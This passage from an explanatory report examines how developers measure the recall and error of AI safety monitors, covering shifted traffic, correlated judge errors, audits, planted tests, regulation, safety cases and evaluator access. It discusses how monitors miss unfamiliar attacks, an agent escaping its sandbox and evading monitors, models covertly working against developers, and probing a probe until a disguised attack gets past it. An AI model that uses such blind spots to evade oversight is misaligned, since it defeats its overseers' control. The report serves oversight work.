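- ε_S(h) is its error on the old traffic (S, for source), which the developer can estimate from old labels.
- ½d̂ measures how different the two kinds of traffic look to this family of classifiers. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on the old sample and on the new one. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs. A developer can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell old exchanges from new ones.
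- The square root allows for the limited number m of unlabelled exchanges in each sample. D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is.
- λ is the combined error on old and new traffic of the one classifier in the family that does best on both together.

The developer can't measure λ without labels from the new traffic, because λ includes an error rate on that traffic. Suppose the first three terms are 5%, 4% and 1% in each of two situations. In the first, some probe does well on both the old and the new traffic, so λ might be 1%, and the new error is at most 11%. In the second, harmless phrases have become slang for drugs, so no probe can classify them correctly in both periods. λ might then be 30%, which raises the limit to 40%.

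The bound is also far too loose to give a useful number for most monitors. A linear probe on 8,192 activations has a VC dimension of 8,193. With 10 million unlabelled exchanges from each period and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 66%. The bound also limits only the overall error, which a probe can keep at 0.001% in the running example by never flagging anything. It is mainly useful for showing which assumption a developer makes when relying on old results.

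Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data without assumptions that fix how the new labels depend on the inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data.

An invented case with more frequent harm shows why. Out of 1,000 old exchanges, 100 were harmful, and the monitor flagged 80 of them plus 90 harmless ones, making 170 flags. This week it flags 310 of 1,000. There are two standard explanations:

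| Assumption | Harmful exchanges now | Missed | False alarms | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unflagged exchanges are as likely to be harmful as before (covariate shift) | 163 | 17 | 164 | 18% |
| The monitor catches the same share of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones as before (label shift) | 300 | 60 | 70 | 13% |

Both rows have the same unlabelled data, with 310 flagged exchanges and 690 unflagged ones. The developer could calculate the error if it knew which assumption held. Otherwise, the number of missed cases could be 17 or 60, or something else if neither assumption holds.

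Garg and colleagues offer a practical method, average thresholded confidence, for estimating a classifier's error on new data without labels. If the classifier was wrong on 5% of the old data, the developer finds the confidence level below which 5% of the old cases fall. If 8% of the new cases fall below that level, the estimated new error is 8%. On a range of shifted datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of change. It will underestimate the error of a monitor that confidently passes a new kind of attack, so it is better suited to deciding when to collect labels than to replacing them. Anomaly scores can also inform that decision.

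### Several monitors, the same mistakes

Suppose that the developer runs a second monitor on all traffic, also with 90% recall, and investigates an exchange if either monitor flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, which is one harmful exchange a day. If the misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is

0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.39, both monitors miss 4.5% of cases. Adding the second monitor then reduces the daily misses from ten to between four and five. A developer who multiplied the monitors' separate miss rates would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of more than four.

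Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine language models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

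n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

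Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagreed, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Errors might be less correlated on clear cases of harm. But other tasks give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt. In this study, the panel did beat every individual judge. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Different judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results.

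Using more accurate models as monitors may not stop them from missing the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Combining monitors that work differently is more promising, such as the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested. But their study measured the correlation between the monitors' scores, and a developer would need the correlation between their misses. Measuring that requires labelled harmful cases that at least one monitor missed.

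The audit is also weaker if the reviewer tends to miss the same cases as the probe. If the reviewer's misses and the probe's had a correlation of 0.39, a reviewer with 90% recall overall would recognise only about 55% of the cases that the probe missed. The upper limit on missed cases after a clean audit would then be about 109 a day instead of 60. A developer who calculated the limit from the reviewer's overall recall would get 67.

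### Getting better evidence

The most obvious improvement on random review is to review the exchanges where misses are likely. If eight of the ten missed cases are among the 1% of unflagged exchanges with the highest probe scores, reviewing that 1% takes about 100,000 reviews a day and finds eight cases, whereas 500,000 random reviews a day find one case every two days. Harmful cases that the second stage dismissed are even easier to find, since the two-stage example has nine among about 9,900 dismissed exchanges.

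Targeted reviews find more cases but don't replace random ones. If the developer uses 100,000 reviews on the highest scores and the other 400,000 on a random sample of the rest, and the random reviews find nothing, the rest could still contain about 73 missed cases, slightly more than before. The two cases with low scores may also be the most important, because they could be a kind of attack that the probe can't detect.

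Which cases to audit depends on how people use the system. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) examines models that select promising designs so that researchers can skip some experiments. In one task, a model had an error rate of 4.8% over all designs, but none of the designs it selected failed. An audit of its selections correctly passed the model, although an audit of random designs would have rejected it. About 300 rounds of checking selections would be enough to certify a failure rate below 1%. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to sample extra sessions in which it could delete data or move money, since a miss there does the most damage.

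Developers can also plant test cases by sending known harmful exchanges through the live system in a safe form. If the probe flags 270 out of 300, its recall on such cases is between about 86% and 93%. Ordinary traffic would take three days to supply that many harmful exchanges, and nobody would know which ones they were. If the planted exchanges go through the normal route, developers also learn whether the monitor is on and whether anybody opens the alerts. They can measure the reviewers' recall in the same way, by planting cases in the reviewers' queue.

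The result applies only to the kinds of cases that the developer planted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about stress tests, in which an auditor checks whether paraphrases or misspellings of relevant items get past a filter. If none of 300 items has a variant that gets past, the escape rate is below about 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. This bound applies only to variants that the same procedure would generate, and an attacker can use a different one.

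Some labels arrive weeks later, through complaints, police requests or incident reports. Because they come from outside the monitoring system, they may reveal failures that both the probe and its reviewers missed. If outside reports identify 50 harmful exchanges from March and the probe flagged 40 of them, its recall on reported harm was 80%. This figure excludes harm that victims never notice, and recent months always appear less harmful than they were because many reports haven't arrived yet. Developers can also turn late cases into new evaluations, as OpenAI did with the failures of its long-running agent.

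A developer can't use the same cases to improve a monitor and to certify the improved version. Suppose last month's audit found 15 cases that a probe missed, and the developer lowers the probe's threshold until it catches all 15. The labels on those cases have then served as training data, so the developer needs a fresh random sample to find out what the new version misses.

The reviewer also needs a new check after the monitored model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for different models. Suppose that a reviewer recognises 90% of the old model's harmful replies but only 70% of the new model's, perhaps because the new one words them more carefully. If both models produce 100 harmful replies a day, the reviewer would find 90 before the change and 70 after it. This 22% drop would look like an improvement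 in safety, although the number of harmful replies hadn't changed. To detect the error, people would have to label a sample of the new model's replies, including some that the reviewer had passed.

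## What do laws and safety frameworks require, and can this evidence meet them?

A developer that has measured a monitor's error rates may still have to satisfy regulators, auditors and business customers. Some rules require a process, such as recording incidents. Others require a measured result, such as recall on a stated set of cases, or a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The laws mostly require a process, which is the easiest of the three to provide and the weakest evidence that a monitor works.

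### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues on monitoring deployed AI systems. It imposes no duties. The researchers held three workshops in 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies the evidence on probes and other automated monitors, and is not from NIST.

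| Category | NIST's question | What automated monitors can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Warnings of changed traffic, and error rates from labelled samples |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Little, though server logs can show whether the monitor was running |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, with high-quality outputs? | Flags for individual bad replies, but not how users respond to them |
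| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Recall on attacks and harmful requests |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Records that the monitor ran and that somebody acted on its alerts |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Almost nothing, since the harm may be invisible in any one exchange |

Attendees often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. They wanted baselines, and thresholds for how far a system could drift before someone had to review it. One complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results altogether. Incident reports are hard to compare because each database uses its own criteria, and companies have little incentive to share what they learn.

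A regulator therefore has no accepted standard that it could require a monitor to pass. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test any methods. Their review covered papers only up to June 2025, before most of the experiments on probes and anomaly detection. They also left open how monitoring differs from an audit. One attendee wondered how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

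### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan. The article requires this process but sets no minimum recall. However, the Act also requires high-risk systems to stay appropriately accurate, which a provider could hardly show without measured results.

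Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

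A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Developers who sign it must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) lists the report's contents, which include evaluations, mitigations, reports from external evaluators, and five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The Code also requires the developer to justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer who relies on a probe could write in the report that its justification no longer holds if prompts grow longer than those it tested, or if it fine-tunes the model.

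Five samples are enough to show what an evaluation looks like, but not how reliable it is. If 20% of the cases in an evaluation had wrong labels, there would be a 33% chance that none of them appeared among the five. The samples also consist of text, so the AI Office couldn't use them to check a probe. Text may also become less informative about a model's reasoning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by TNW, thinks that GPT-6 Astra can solve hard competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, urged developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results. Those results would help the AI Office decide how much to rely on a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

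### US rules and voluntary commitments

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require an outside audit or set a performance standard for monitors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets this law and the EU Code. It uses the laws' compute thresholds to decide which models it covers, whereas the company's older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them and may define catastrophic risk differently. A monitoring result that supports a claim under one framework may therefore need further argument under the other.

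California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a case depends on incident records, so some companies may become warier of sharing them. Rao and colleagues already list legal exposure among the obstacles to transparency.

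Six technology companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. OpenAI describes its part as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. This is again a commitment to a process, although an assessor might well produce measured results.

### Safety cases

Developers' frameworks come closer to requiring a conclusion about risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around published Risk Reports that assess the risk from its models. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers developed safety cases for safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a tool for self-regulation and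 government regulation.

A safety case argues that a system is safe but does not prove it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines include live monitoring with high recall and tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts.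 IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese-language news report, adds that the guidelines call for several senior managers to review each case, with any of them able to veto the run. The guidelines also call for managers' performance reviews to cover the safety case and the response to incidents.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. For deployment, OpenAI describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employees and another before it moves to customers. Approval shows that the review took place, but outsiders would have to read the argument to judge whether it was sound.

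Suppose that a safety case claims an agent will not do serious damage during a training run. One branch of the argument might be that the agent can't leave its sandbox. Another might be that if it does, monitors will catch it in time. Three figures determine how often the second branch holds:

share of escapes stopped = coverage × recall × timely response

Coverage is the share of escapes that happen where the monitor is running, and recall is the share of those that it flags. Timely response is the share of flagged escapes that are stopped before they do damage. With invented values of 95%, 90% and 80%, the system stops 68% of escapes. Raising recall to 99% would increase this to 75%, while an automatic pause that raised timely response to 99% would increase it to 85%, so the developer should probably build the pause before improving the probe. Tests on saved transcripts measure only recall,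 so they would miss gaps in coverage like those that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

Multiplying the probabilities of the two branches gives the risk of damage only if the monitors' failure rate describes agents that are capable of escaping. If an agent escapes in 1% of runs and the monitors fail to stop 32% of those escapes, the chance of damage is about 0.3% per run. But an agent that can find an unknown flaw in a sandbox may also be better than average at evading monitors. If so, a developer who measured recall on ordinary misbehaviour would underestimate the risk.

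| Requirement | What it asks for | Monitoring evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A process, which in practice needs measured results | Logs, tests for changed traffic, regular labelled samples |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A process | Incident records and confirmed alerts, alongside model evaluations |
| Code of Practice, Model Report | Measured results and a conclusion about risk | Recall and false positive rate, with the conditions of the test |
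| California's frontier AI law | A process | Incident records and a description of the monitoring |
| White House Accord | A process | An outside check that monitors run and people respond |
| OpenAI's safety cases | A conclusion about a training run | Coverage, recall on planted and replayed incidents, response times |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A conclusion about risk | The same, plus audits for hidden motives and their success rates |

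Existing monitors can supply the evidence for the process duties if the developer keeps good records. They can also supply measured results for known harms and familiar traffic. This evidence cannot show on its own that a catastrophe is very unlikely, because even the better monitors miss a substantial share of unfamiliar attacks. The safety case would have to rest mainly on other grounds, such as containment or the model's inability to cause one.

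### Who can check the evidence

Most outsiders, including business customers, can't repeat a developer's measurements because they see only the text the model produces. Regulators have more power, at least in law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Signatories of the Code also commit to giving independent evaluators access to their models after release, including any chain of thought.

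The case for wider access is partly practical. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. In October 2026, METR argued that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

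OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months.
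- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of the monitors still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

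Two of the claims Apollo will assess bear directly on monitoring. The first is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It is only as strong as the second, which is that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms at least let readers see where the evidence is incomplete.

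Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

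Access also has to come with enough time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

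Developers have legitimate reasons to limit outsiders' access. Logs may contain personal data that developers can't legally share without consent, and they may have promised business customers confidentiality. Removing names doesn't always make logs anonymous, because the times and details of an agent's activity can identify its user. Anyone with copies of a probe, its threshold and the model it reads could privately test ways to disguise an attack until one evaded the probe. Training data and code are also trade secrets. But a company can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell when it is doing so.

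An auditor could avoid most of these problems by planting its own secret test cases in the live service, with the developer's permission. The developer would then hand over only a log of which test cases it flagged and when someone responded, so the auditor wouldn't need to see users' conversations, model weights or thresholds. The auditor would still need a labelled sample of ordinary traffic to find the false positive rate, and it couldn't use this method to look for a hidden motive.

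With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, auditors can read the activations, but neither they nor the developer can see how people use the model. One attendee at the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer could publish a probe with the weights, but whoever runs the model could leave it off. They could also fine-tune the model, which often made probes less accurate in Duan's tests. The EU AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, whose providers must report serious incidents that they may never hear about. For open-weight models, much of the usage data that Stein and colleagues want governments to collect would have to come from the companies that host the models.
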